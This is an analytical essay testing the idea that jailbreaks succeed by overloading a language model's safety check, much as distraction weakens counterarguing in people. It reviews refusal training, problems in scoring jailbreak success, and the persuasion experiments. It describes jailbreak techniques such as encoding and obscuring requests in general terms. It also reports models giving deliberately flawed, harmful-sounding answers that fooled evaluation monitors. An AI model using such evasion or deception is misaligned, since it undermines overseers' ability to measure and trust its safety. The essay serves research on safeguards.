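# Distraction and reduced scrutiny as an explanation of language model jailbreaks

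## Jailbreaks, refusals and the comparison with a distracted listener

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. People use these models to answer questions, write code and hold conversations, and developers train them to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a false pretext. Others mainly make the request hard to process by encoding it, blurring it, burying it in a long text or attaching a second task.

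One possible explanation of why a hard-to-read request might help an attacker compares the model with a distracted listener. In some persuasion experiments, people accepted a weak message more readily when they were distracted, apparently because the distraction interrupted counterarguing, which means silently forming objections to a message while hearing it. If the explanation is right, a hard-to-read request similarly interferes with whatever processing leads a model to refuse.

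### How safety training produces refusals

Developers add refusals to a model after its initial training, by fine-tuning it on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ that the model should give, and training adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The training set, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes it, mixes ordinary prompts and answers with toxic prompts whose paired answer is a refusal. The formula treats both alike. Nothing in it builds a separate safety module; the model learns to produce refusals after some inputs in the same way that it learns to produce recipes after others. A little of this data goes a long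 way. According to the same paper, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage of training at OpenAI, which is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the older form of the method, the rating for a safety-related prompt depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

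Models trained to refuse can be poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took three open models without safety training and taught them to refuse by different methods. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of a set of harmful prompts, some plain and some in jailbroken form. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 34.3%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous from 6.0% to 59.6%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut compliance with the harmful prompts to 1.2%, but the model still refused about a third of the harmless ones.

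Wording alone can determine whether a model refuses a request. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious.

o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that its training taught it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its chain of thought. Since OpenAI had also trained o3 to consult written safety rules in that text, part of what happened is visible. For the refused prompt, the chain of thought classes the request as help with an explosive device and concludes that policy requires a refusal. For the neutral prompt, the steps that Yuan and colleagues print plan the calculation. Explicit reasoning about whether to answer a request is called deliberate scrutiny here. A model that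 writes no chain of thought has to get from harmful request to refusal inside its internal computation, where nobody can simply read it.

"Safety check" here means whatever processing in the model, visible or not, recognises a request as harmful and leads to refusal. It need not be a single component. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that separates recognising harm from carrying out the refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data weakened refusals, although a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the model's internal activity. A weakened check might therefore mean that the model failed to recognise the harm, or that it recognised the harm and answered anyway.

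### How researchers score an attack

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines an attack as applying a transformation $T$ to a harmful request $x$ and sending the result to the model $M$. A judge then compares the answer with $x$, not with the transformed prompt. If the model only decodes an encoded request, the attack has therefore failed, even though the model followed the prompt literally.

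The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set $D$ for which the attack draws a harmful and relevant answer. Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, an experiment on encoded requests, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(x,\,M(T(x)))=\text{unsafe}\big].$$

This version allows one answer per request, but many papers allow more, which can greatly raise the success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of two attacks in which one got a single answer per request and the other got the best of 392. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak,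 to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. A curve of success against difficulty therefore means little unless every point on it allows the same number of tries.

The other weak point is the judge, which is usually another language model, either a safety classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions. Judges tend to overcount successful jailbreaks because harmful-sounding text is easier to detect than harmful content. An answer may open with agreement and then give nothing useful, or invent instructions that would not work. Repeated attempts make this worse, since one false positive among hundreds of answers is enough to record a success.

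In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers that attacks had drawn from four models, and found that automated judges did little better than chance. The labellers saw only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so the finding applies to contested cases, not to the many obvious refusals. But flagged answers are the ones counted in a success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

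Automated judges also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. The dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all chat models, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

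These errors vary, so they can change the shape of a curve as well as shift it up or down. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used five models from different companies to check each apparent success and kept those that at least four classified as harmful. The share kept ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target model.

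Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for why this matters. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take an invented case in which an attack truly succeeds 10% of the time at both light and heavy difficulty, and the judge catches 90% of real successes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the fluent refusals that light difficulty produces, but 30% of the muddled answers that heavy difficulty produces. The measured rate climbs from 13.5% to 36%, with no change at all in the model's safety. The worry is realistic: one judge that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss had scored answers made up entirely of placeholder symbols as successful attacks, until the researchers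 using it filtered them out.

Huang and colleagues removed false alarms by having people check every answer that their automated judge had flagged and keep only those that were practical, relevant and specific. Their rates are probably too low, if anything, because nobody looked for harmful answers that the judge had missed.

### Two ways for an attack to fail

A low success rate can mean that the model refused, or that it could not work out what the attacker wanted. Franco's results show how little the rate alone settles. Fixed disguises, among them standard encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% against its Fable 5. Recent models evidently resist the familiar tricks. Whether they read the encoded requests and refused them, or in some cases misread them, does not follow from those percentages. (Franco also did not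 vary how hard the encodings were, so the figures cannot show whether some intermediate difficulty would work better.)

If a model behaves like a distracted listener, attacks should fail at light load because the model refuses, and at very heavy load because it loses the request. Success rates are low in both cases, so testing the comparison depends on telling refusals apart from lost requests.

Huang and colleagues sorted their failures into stock refusals, incoherent text, and terse, empty replies that mostly repeated the input. They took the refusals as a sign that the safety mechanisms were working, and the other two as merely poor performance.

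Incoherent text does seem to indicate lost comprehension, but empty or unhelpful answers are harder to interpret, because a model can hold back without saying so. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* uses a separate label, deflection, for answers that neither refuse nor provide the harmful content. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do something similar, giving general, non-operational guidance where a full answer would break the rules. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some models met harmful requests with answers that sounded harmful but contained subtle errors that made them harmless. Those answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study. A useless answer may therefore be a disguised refusal, and if it is, a researcher who attributes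 it to lost comprehension will wrongly conclude that the jailbreak failed by distracting the model too much.

The better remedy is to measure comprehension separately from compliance. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) presented requests as degraded images and scored both how accurately each model could transcribe the text and how often it complied.

### The hypothesis and what it has to show

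The hypothesis is that recovering a request, composing an answer and checking the request for harm all draw on a limited capacity in the model. On this account, a request that is harder to process takes more of that capacity to recover and leaves less for the safety check, so the model complies with requests it would have refused in plain form. If the input gets harder still, the model can no longer recover the request, and compliance falls again. Huang and colleagues propose a version of this called computational overload, and Song and colleagues propose another called cognitive overload. The hypothesis is analogous to explanations of how distraction affects persuasion.

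| Distracted listener | Language model |
| --- | --- |
| Message | Harmful request |
| Distraction: a second demand on attention | Load: how hard the input is to process |
| Counterarguing | Safety check |
| Acceptance of the message | Compliance with the request |
| Comprehension of the message | Recovering the request well enough to act on it |

Let $c$ be the probability that the model recovers the request at a given load, and $s$ the probability that the safety check stops a request the model has recovered. Leaving judge error aside, the success rate is $c(1-s)$. With invented numbers, a plain request with $c=1$ and $s=0.98$ would succeed 2% of the time. Moderate load, with $c=0.9$ and $s=0.5$, would raise the success rate to 45%. Heavy load, with $c=0.05$ and the same $s$, would lower it to 2.5%.

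So the check has to weaken before comprehension fails. If $c$ and $s$ collapsed at the same point, there would be no range in which the model could still follow the request but no longer reliably refused it.

It is harder to show that load lowers $s$ by using up capacity, and that this causes the rise. The same three numbers would appear if safety training had never covered encoded text, so that the model's refusals did not carry over to it. Huang and colleagues explicitly present their overload account as an alternative to that explanation. We cannot tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right, because any disguise that works at some strength and makes the request unreadable at a greater strength will produce a rise and a fall, regardless of why it works. Evidence for the hypothesis has to come from other sources, such as experiments that add load without disguising the request,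 or measurements of the check inside the model.

The table also omits two differences between people and models. First, people often counterargue to defend a view they already hold. A model has no prior attitude of that kind, and refuses because training has made refusal likely after certain inputs. Second, distraction helps a weak argument by keeping the listener from forming objections to it, but a bare request for instructions offers no reasons to object to. The check only has to recognise what is being requested, which might take far less capacity than composing objections. If so, load would have little to interrupt. Later sections test both differences against the experiments on people and on models.

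## How distraction weakens counterarguing in people

The comparison between a model and a distracted listener goes back to an experiment that Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby published in 1964, in *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications*. College students heard a recorded speech by a professor denouncing college fraternities. One group watched a film of the professor giving the speech, while the other watched *Day of the Painter*, an amusing short film unrelated to fraternities. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, report that the speech was more persuasive for the students who watched the amusing film, as Festinger and Maccoby had predicted.

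They reasoned that counterarguing takes attention, and that the amusing film used up some of it. The students could still hear the speech, but they had less opportunity to think of objections.

A difference in opinion between the two groups does not show that distraction weakened counterarguing, because a funny film might also put people in a good mood and make them more favorable to whatever they are hearing. Osterhouse and Brock (1970), in *Distraction Increases Yielding to Propaganda by Inhibiting Counterarguing*, instead used flashing lights, which are unlikely to entertain anyone, and counted the counterarguments that people produced. When listeners disagreed with the message, distraction reduced the number of counterarguments and increased attitude change.

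This is better evidence because it includes a measure of the process that distraction supposedly interrupts. But causation between the two results could run in the opposite direction, since someone who has accepted a proposal for some other reason will also list fewer objections to it.

### Weak and strong messages

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, devised a more precise test of whether distraction works by interrupting listeners' thoughts. If it does, its effect should depend on which thoughts it interrupts. Distraction should make a poor argument more persuasive, because it interrupts mostly objections, and a good argument less persuasive, because it interrupts mostly agreement.

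In the first experiment, 132 students heard one of two messages about university tuition, one easy to rebut and the other hard. While listening, students in the distraction conditions kept track of Xs that flashed on a screen. There were four levels of distraction, from none to high, and the Xs came faster at the higher levels. The table shows agreement with the easily rebutted message (higher numbers mean more agreement) and the number of arguments students could recall.

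| Distraction | Agreement with the weak message | Arguments recalled, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.84 | 3.8 |
| Low | −0.46 | 4.0 |
| Medium | −0.17 | 3.7 |
| High | 0.23 | 2.5 |

As distraction increased, agreement with the weak message rose at every step, while the number of counterarguments fell from 3.75 to 1.72. Agreement with the strong message fell as distraction increased.

Recall hardly changed between no distraction and medium distraction, but agreement with the weak message rose by 0.67, more than half of the total increase. So in this range, people still took in the message but resisted it less. This result matters most for the comparison with jailbreaks, because the distraction hypothesis can hold only if models have a similar range.

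At high distraction, recall dropped by about a third, but agreement with the weak message was highest. The fall in counterarguments is harder to interpret at this level, because students who missed some of the arguments had fewer to object to. The clearest evidence for interrupted counterarguing therefore comes from the low and medium levels.

The experiment was small, with only about 16 or 17 students in each of its eight groups (four distraction levels for each of two messages). Some of the statistical tests were marginal, meaning they came close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance without clearly passing it. The steady rise across the four distraction levels is more convincing than any comparison between two of them, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

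A second experiment used only two levels of distraction, low and medium, and a message in favour of cutting tuition. The mildly distracted students agreed more with the cut after strong arguments than after weak ones. For the more distracted students, the strength of the arguments made no difference. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, presents this as a switch from a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, to a peripheral route, in which they rely on other cues. The figure's caption labels the second group "highly distracted", but these students had the medium level of distraction, which had not impaired recall in the first experiment. They probably still took in the message, even though the quality of its arguments no longer affected how much they agreed with it.

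### Interrupting the dominant response

The principle that Petty, Wells and Brock drew from these results is that distraction inhibits whichever response is dominant. If a message would mainly provoke objections, distraction makes it more persuasive, and if it would mainly provoke favourable thoughts, distraction makes it less persuasive. Here is a simple way to write the idea down (it is an illustration, not an equation that they fitted to their data):

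$$A = A_0 + (1-d)(F-C).$$

$A_0$ and $A$ are the listener's attitudes before and after the message. $F$ and $C$ are how strongly the favourable thoughts and the counterarguments it provokes would shift an attentive listener's attitude, and $d$ is the share of this thinking that distraction prevents. For a weak message, $F$ is smaller than $C$, so an attentive listener becomes less favourable. Distraction reduces this loss, so $A$ rises as $d$ grows. For a strong message, $F$ is larger than $C$, so $A$ falls as $d$ grows.

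In this simple version, complete distraction returns both listeners to $A_0$, so it keeps a bad argument from backfiring but doesn't win anyone over. Real listeners may also be swayed by a confident tone or a likeable speaker, which the formula leaves out. We can't tell from the four agreement scores above how much of the rise was real persuasion, because all of those students had heard the message. That would take a comparison with people who had not.

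A person who is too distracted to counterargue falls back on an existing opinion, which may well be hostile to the message. For a model whose refusal is interrupted, the nearest equivalent is probably its behaviour before safety training. The Llama model that Nguyen and colleagues tested complied with most harmful prompts before that training. If load does interrupt the safety check, it could therefore affect a model more than distraction affects a person.

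Distracted listeners treated good and bad arguments more alike. By the same principle, load should make models' responses to harmful and harmless requests more alike, whereas a simple account in which distraction makes people gullible would predict only that models become more obliging. An experiment that measures only harmful requests would miss any change in responses to harmless ones.

Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, had 67 students read strong or weak arguments for a new university examination, without distraction, and list their thoughts. About 60% of the thoughts were unfavourable after the weak arguments, compared with 46% after the strong ones. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. Even the strong arguments drew many objections, so the dominant response may lead by only a small margin.

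That may be less of a problem for the comparison with models. A well-trained model refuses a plainly worded request for weapon instructions nearly every time, so there is little doubt that refusal is the dominant response.

### Effort justification, the rival explanation

In *The Relation between Distraction and Persuasion* (1973), Baron, Baron and Miller proposed a different explanation of the same experiments, based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their beliefs. Following a speech through flashing lights takes effort. A student who freely chose to do it for little reward would feel this discomfort if the speech seemed not worth hearing, and could remove it by deciding that the speech was rather good. On this account, distraction increases persuasion because people justify their effort, and it need not interrupt counterarguing to have this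 effect.

Effort justification can explain both the drop in counterarguments and the change in attitude that Osterhouse and Brock found, because a listener who has decided to value the speech will probably report fewer objections to it.

Effort justification and interrupted thinking predict different results for strong messages. Following a speech through a distraction takes about as much effort whether its arguments are good or bad, so effort justification predicts that agreement should rise in both cases. In Petty, Wells and Brock's first experiment, distraction raised agreement with the weak message and lowered agreement with the strong one. Interrupted thinking predicts this interaction between distraction and message strength, but effort justification has no obvious way to explain it.

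The interaction is consistent with some effort justification. Suppose that effort makes every message slightly more persuasive, and that distraction also interrupts thinking. Both effects would make the weak message more persuasive, while the strong message would still become less persuasive as long as the interruption had a larger effect than the effort. Justified effort could therefore explain some of the weak message's gain. But interrupted thinking must be part of the explanation, because effort justification alone would not have made the strong message less persuasive.

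This rival account can probably be set aside for models, because it depends on a person feeling uncomfortable about a choice, and nothing in the jailbreak experiments requires a model to feel that way. This slightly strengthens the comparison between people and models. The part of the human effect that might carry over to models also has the better experimental support.

### Judging an argument without using the judgement

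To form an opinion about a claim, a listener has to understand it, judge whether it is plausible and whether its consequences would be good, and then combine those judgements. Distraction could interrupt any of these steps, and Albarracin and Wyer designed their main experiments to find out which.

In the first of these, 83 psychology students read a newsletter of about 650 words in favour of comprehensive examinations at their university. It contained either four strong arguments, such as higher starting salaries for graduates, or four weak ones, such as the claim that anxiety about the exams would improve performance. Recorded coffee-shop noise played throughout. While reading, the high-distraction groups also heard a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student. Everyone had five minutes and could read the newsletter only once, so distracted students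 could not catch up by rereading.

Among the undistracted students, attitudes toward voting for the exams were 2.61 points more favourable after strong arguments than after weak ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. Among the distracted students the difference was 0.62. This is much the same pattern as in Petty, Wells and Brock's second experiment, 25 years later and with a different kind of distraction. (A shrinking gap does not reveal how much the weak message gained and how much the strong one lost.)

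The distracted students could apparently still tell strong arguments from weak ones, but they made little use of this when forming their attitudes. Albarracin and Wyer also asked students to rate how likely each claimed consequence was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings were higher for strong arguments than for weak ones by 2.08 points among undistracted students and 2.10 points among distracted students. For ratings of how desirable the consequences were, the gap was 4.33 points without distraction and 3.22 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

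Albarracin and Wyer conclude that distraction disrupts the step of combining judgements into an attitude. They point out that if distraction had stopped readers from refuting the newsletter's claims, their ratings of those claims should have changed, and they did not. This result is hard to reconcile with the usual counterarguing explanation. However, the students rated the claims after reading, when the loud conversation had stopped, so some may have first judged the claims while filling in the questionnaire. It is puzzling, then, that distraction affected only their overall attitudes, which they reported in the same questionnaire, but the timing leaves some doubt about what happened while they were reading.

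If Albarracin and Wyer are right, the effect of distraction on people resembles what happens when a model recognises that a request is harmful and answers it anyway. An experimenter who tested only whether the model still recognised harm would miss this failure.

The same experiment bears on the suspicion about Festinger and Maccoby's amusing film. Before the reading, Albarracin and Wyer put some students in a good mood by having them write a letter about a happy experience and giving them a glass of Coke. They put others in a bad mood with a letter about something that had made them angry and a glass of bitter tonic water. Among distracted readers, the good mood made attitudes to the exams 1.79 points more favourable than the bad mood did. Among undistracted readers, it made them slightly less favourable, by 0.73 points. So an amusing film could have persuaded the fraternity students both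 by distracting them and by giving them a pleasant feeling that distracted people are prone to mistake for an opinion about the topic.

### What extra time did

If distraction interrupts a process that takes time, more time might allow people to finish it. Albarracin and Wyer tested this by repeating the experiment with 164 other students, who had ten minutes with the newsletter instead of five. They measured the difference in attitude between readers of strong and weak arguments.

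| Readers | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undistracted | 2.61 | 1.05 |
| Distracted | 0.62 | 1.10 |

When students had ten minutes, distraction no longer reduced the effect of argument strength on attitudes. Albarracin and Wyer took this as evidence that the extra time had let distracted readers do the thinking that distraction had prevented. Their statistical models give this interpretation some support. For distracted students with five minutes, a model in which attitudes shaped judgements of the consequences fitted better than the reverse model, but with ten minutes the reverse model fitted at least as well.

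But distracted and undistracted readers became alike largely because the undistracted ones responded less to the quality of the arguments. Their figure in the table fell by more than one and a half points, while the distracted readers' figure rose by only about half a point. If time had simply repaired the damage, the distracted readers' figure should have climbed towards 2.61. Albarracin and Wyer plausibly suggest that undistracted readers used the extra minutes to bring in what they already believed about exams, which then counted for more than the newsletter's claims.

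Comparing the five-minute and ten-minute figures also calls for caution because they come from separate experiments with different students, who were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Women, for example, made up 54% of the participants in the five-minute experiment and 73% in the ten-minute one. At best, the extra time helped people use the arguments. It did not stop them from being influenced by things unrelated to the arguments, since mood still affected distracted readers (1.16) more than undistracted ones (−0.28).

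### The size of the effect, and attempts to find it again

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. The most systematic attempt to combine them, Buller's 1986 meta-analysis, statistically summarized 38 studies and found little support for the counterarguing hypothesis. Distractions unrelated to the communication, such as lights or noise, generally reduced attitude change by reducing comprehension. Buller described the overall effect of such distractions as "moderate at best".

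This appears to contradict Festinger and Maccoby. Averaging may explain part of the conflict. In Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment, distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less persuasive, so an analysis that pooled the two could find almost no effect, or a small negative one, even though distraction had changed what people thought. The average across 38 studies therefore depends on which kinds of message the researchers used.

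Buller warned that the hypothesis may not have had a fair test because of questions about how researchers measured counterarguments. Researchers usually have to ask listeners about their silent objections afterwards, when the listeners may have forgotten some and thought of others. Stiff and Mongeau report that Buller found distraction had a consistently stronger negative relationship with comprehension than with counterarguing. This might be partly because comprehension is easier to measure, since questions about what the message contained have definite right answers.

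I would not explain the whole result away like this, and neither should anyone who wants to apply it to jailbreaks.

Distraction makes people understand less of a message as well as raise fewer objections to it, and across the studies that Buller combined, the loss of comprehension seems to have mattered more. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strong the distraction is. According to Stiff and Mongeau, several researchers have noted that only a substantial distraction reduces comprehension enough to make a message less effective, which fits the recall scores in Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment.

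Later and lesser-known studies are mixed too. In a 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Philip Tetlock compared no distraction with a low-effort and a high-effort distraction. He found no effect on comprehension, acceptance of the message, attitudes or people's reactions to what they heard. The messages attacked cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people rarely have to defend them. Tetlock argued that the result fits the counterarguing account better than the dissonance account. People have few objections ready when somebody attacks a truism, so distraction has little to interrupt. Under the dissonance account, the high-effort distraction should still have had an effect, because it gave people effort to justify.

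The argument is clever but not very well supported. Participants who had received counterarguments in advance produced more objections to the message. Distraction should have interrupted those objections, but apparently it did not. Comprehension did not change either, so the distractions may have been too mild. The groups were also small, with 100 people spread across two experiments of six conditions each, or about eight per condition. Tetlock called for a further test with a topic that was not a truism.

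Stiff and Mongeau describe five 2015 studies in which Kupor and Tormala had more success with interruptions. In one, a stranger broke into a presentation to ask for directions; in another, a video paused as if it were loading. Interrupted people had more favourable thoughts about the message and stronger intentions to act on it. Kupor and Tormala attribute this to curiosity about what came next, while Stiff and Mongeau think that interrupted counterarguing would explain it equally well. But an interruption pauses the message rather than competing with it for attention, so these studies provide less evidence about load than the ones with flashing lights. Jeong and Hwang's 2012 finding that multitasking reduces both comprehension and counterarguing is closer to the original idea.

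Buller's analysis also showed that the effect of a distraction depends on its source. Distractions caused by the speaker, such as standing too close or using intense language, made speakers with high credibility more persuasive (an average correlation of 0.15 with attitude change) and those with low credibility less persuasive (−0.10). These effects are small; a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes. Such distractions had almost no correlation with counterarguing (0.00) or recall (−0.02), and seem to have worked by drawing attention to the speaker.

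Jailbreaks can add load in either way. A separate task attached to a plainly worded request resembles the flashing lights, since the task competes for attention from outside the message. When a request is encoded or blurred, the difficulty is part of the message and comes from the person who sent it. A model could treat that difficulty as a reason for suspicion, just as a listener might start to wonder about a speaker who behaves strangely. The encoding or blurring would then give the model more reason to check the request, even though it makes checking harder.

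## Whether persuasion in people falls again under heavy distraction

Distraction can help a persuader only up to a point, because people can't be persuaded by a speech if they take in none of it. Early researchers expected distraction to increase persuasion as long as people could still follow the message. In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model that combined the gain and the loss in one formula.

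### Reception and yielding

McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive the message, which means attending to it and understanding it, and then has to yield to it. Let $R(d)$ be the probability that someone receives the message at distraction level $d$, and $Y(d)$ the probability that someone who has received it yields. The probability of persuasion is then

$$P(d)=R(d)\,Y(d).$$

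The jailbreak success rate $c(1-s)$ has the same form. Recovering the request replaces reception, and getting past the safety check replaces yielding.

Distraction lowers $R$. If the message would mainly provoke objections, distraction should also raise $Y$. It is tempting to conclude that persuasion must therefore rise and then fall, but this doesn't follow. Writing a prime for the rate of change as distraction increases,

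$$\frac{P'}{P}=\frac{Y'}{Y}+\frac{R'}{R}.$$

Reception falls as distraction increases ($R'$ is negative), so persuasion rises only while yielding grows by a larger percentage than reception shrinks. Persuasion follows an inverted U if this is true at low distraction and the opposite is true at high distraction, with the peak where the two percentages are equal.

The invented numbers below show how easily the peak can fail to appear. For both listeners, reception falls at the same rate and yielding rises by 0.04 at each step.

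| Distraction | Reception | Yielding, resistant listener | Persuasion, resistant listener | Yielding, willing listener | Persuasion, willing listener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.80 | 76.0% |
| Light | 0.90 | 0.14 | 12.6% | 0.84 | 75.6% |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.18 | 13.5% | 0.88 | 66.0% |
| Heavy | 0.35 | 0.22 | 7.7% | 0.92 | 32.2% |

Between no distraction and light distraction, reception falls by about 5%, while yielding rises by 0.04 for both listeners. For the resistant listener, that is a 40% increase in yielding, which easily outweighs the loss in reception. For the willing listener, it is an increase of exactly 5%, which does not quite offset the loss, so persuasion declines from the start.

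So the peak depends on how much resistance there was to remove. Yielding can't go above 1, so the willing listener's yielding can rise by at most a quarter, while the resistant listener's could in principle rise tenfold. A model that refuses 98% of plain harmful requests starts at 0.02 and has room for a fiftyfold increase. On this arithmetic, a well-trained model is a much better candidate for a pronounced peak than a mildly sceptical student, although the arithmetic doesn't show that load weakens the model's refusals.

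The formula also helps explain why experiments on people disagree so much. When the message is strong, distraction interrupts agreement, so $Y$ falls along with $R$ and persuasion never rises. Persuasion does rise at first if the message is weak, but an experiment may not use enough distraction to make it fall again. This may have happened in Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment.

### Whether losing the message costs much persuasion

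Persuasion can fall again under heavy distraction only if attitudes depend on how much of the message people take in. Insko, Turnbull and Yandell argued in the mid-1970s that this dependence is weak, and that even large losses of recall barely change attitudes. If they were right, persuasion would start to fall only under very heavy distraction, well beyond what most experiments used.

Their argument is plausible because people can be persuaded by a message without remembering enough of it to do well on a recall test. A student who has forgotten four of a speaker's five arguments for higher tuition may still remember the speaker's position and that it sounded sensible. In McGuire's terms, recall can drop steeply while $R$ hardly changes.

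People can also be persuaded by things other than the arguments. Chaiken (1980) cites research in which people agreed or disagreed mainly because of cues such as the speaker's credibility. In one of these experiments, by Miller and colleagues in 1976, speakers who talked faster seemed more credible and persuaded more people. The researchers found no evidence that comprehension or interrupted counterarguing explained the effect. A listener who misses most of a speech may still notice that the speaker is an eminent doctor, so persuasion need not drop to zero when comprehension of the arguments does.

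Stiff and Mongeau, however, describe two experiments from 1968, one by Haaland and Venkatesan and the other by Vohs and Garrett, in which distraction reduced both recall and acceptance of the message. They also describe a 1976 experiment by Chaiken and Eagly that varied the difficulty of the message itself. People received the same content in either sophisticated or simple language, and in writing, as audio or on video. The difficult version was easiest to understand and most persuasive in writing, where people could reread it. People understood the simple version equally well in all three formats.

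Chaiken and Eagly's result is useful here because the difficulty was part of the message, as it is in an encoded request, and because persuasion varied with comprehension. But writing may have made the difficult message more persuasive for reasons other than comprehension, such as drawing less attention to the speaker.

Buller's meta-analysis supports the link between comprehension and persuasion too. The amount by which an irrelevant distraction reduced attitude change varied with the type of distraction, and Buller suggested that this might reflect how much mental effort people needed to overcome it. That is roughly what a falling side would look like across many studies, although different types of distraction differ in more than the effort they demand. (Stiff and Mongeau write at one point that Buller found a negative correlation between comprehension and attitude change, which would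 mean that people who understood less were persuaded more. This contradicts both Buller's conclusion and their own, so it is probably a slip.)

A person can come to favour a policy after missing most of the argument for it, but a model can't write the instructions an attacker wants without working out what they are for. Distraction heavy enough to prevent comprehension should therefore stop a jailbreak more reliably than it stops persuasion in people.

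### Looking for the whole curve in one experiment

In 1973, Regan and Cheng tried to produce both effects of distraction in a single study. They used one message that was easy to follow but unconvincing, and another that was hard to follow but convincing. Distraction made the first more persuasive and the second less so.

The messages differed in both difficulty and how convincing they were, so these results may not show an inverted U, although they resemble its two sides. The convincing message may have become less persuasive because distracted people could no longer follow it, which would be the falling side. Or people may have followed it well enough, but distraction interrupted their favourable thoughts, as seems to have happened with the strong message in Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment. Separating these explanations would take two more messages, one hard and unconvincing, the other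 easy and convincing. Even then, the study would compare different messages instead of testing one message under light to heavy distraction.

*Persuasion as a function of varying amounts of distraction* (Rosenblatt, 1966) comes closest to showing how persuasion in people changes across the full range of distraction. Four groups received the same message: one saw no slides, one saw irrelevant slides meant to be moderately distracting, and two saw slides meant to be strongly distracting. The moderately distracted group was persuaded significantly more than the undistracted group, and significantly more than one of the two strongly distracted groups.

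With the message held constant, persuasion rose under moderate distraction, then fell in only one of the two strongly distracted groups. A clear fall should have appeared in both. The slides shown to the other group may not have been distracting enough. The slides that did reduce persuasion may also have had some other property, such as being annoying, that had little to do with how much attention they took. Testing only one moderate level of distraction also makes it hard to locate a peak.

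Rosenblatt also found that undistracted people were more suspicious that the message was trying to persuade them. This suspicion may be more relevant to jailbreaks than the number of counterarguments, because noticing a speaker's intent resembles recognising that a request is harmful, and neither requires composing an objection. If distraction does make people less likely to notice intent, the comparison with jailbreaks is less weakened by the fact that a bare request contains no arguments to rebut. But the finding may have another explanation, since people who have been persuaded may be less inclined to call the speaker manipulative.

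### A challenge to the rising side

Romer (1979), in *Distraction, counterarguing and the internalization of attitude change*, questioned whether distraction reduces counterarguing. Earlier studies had mostly used Timothy Brock's index, which counts the objections people produce after hearing the message. Romer used a more direct measure and found that counterarguing increased with distraction.

Romer also tested a wide range of distraction levels. Brock's index did not rise or fall steadily across that range, and researchers expected that attitude change would not either. Romer took this as a sign that the index merely correlates with people's attitudes. The same may be true of the index in Osterhouse and Brock's study.

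Romer argued that distracted people report more agreement because being told to attend to both a message and a distractor puts pressure on them. They may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, or worry about the impression they are making, and so report an attitude they have not really adopted.

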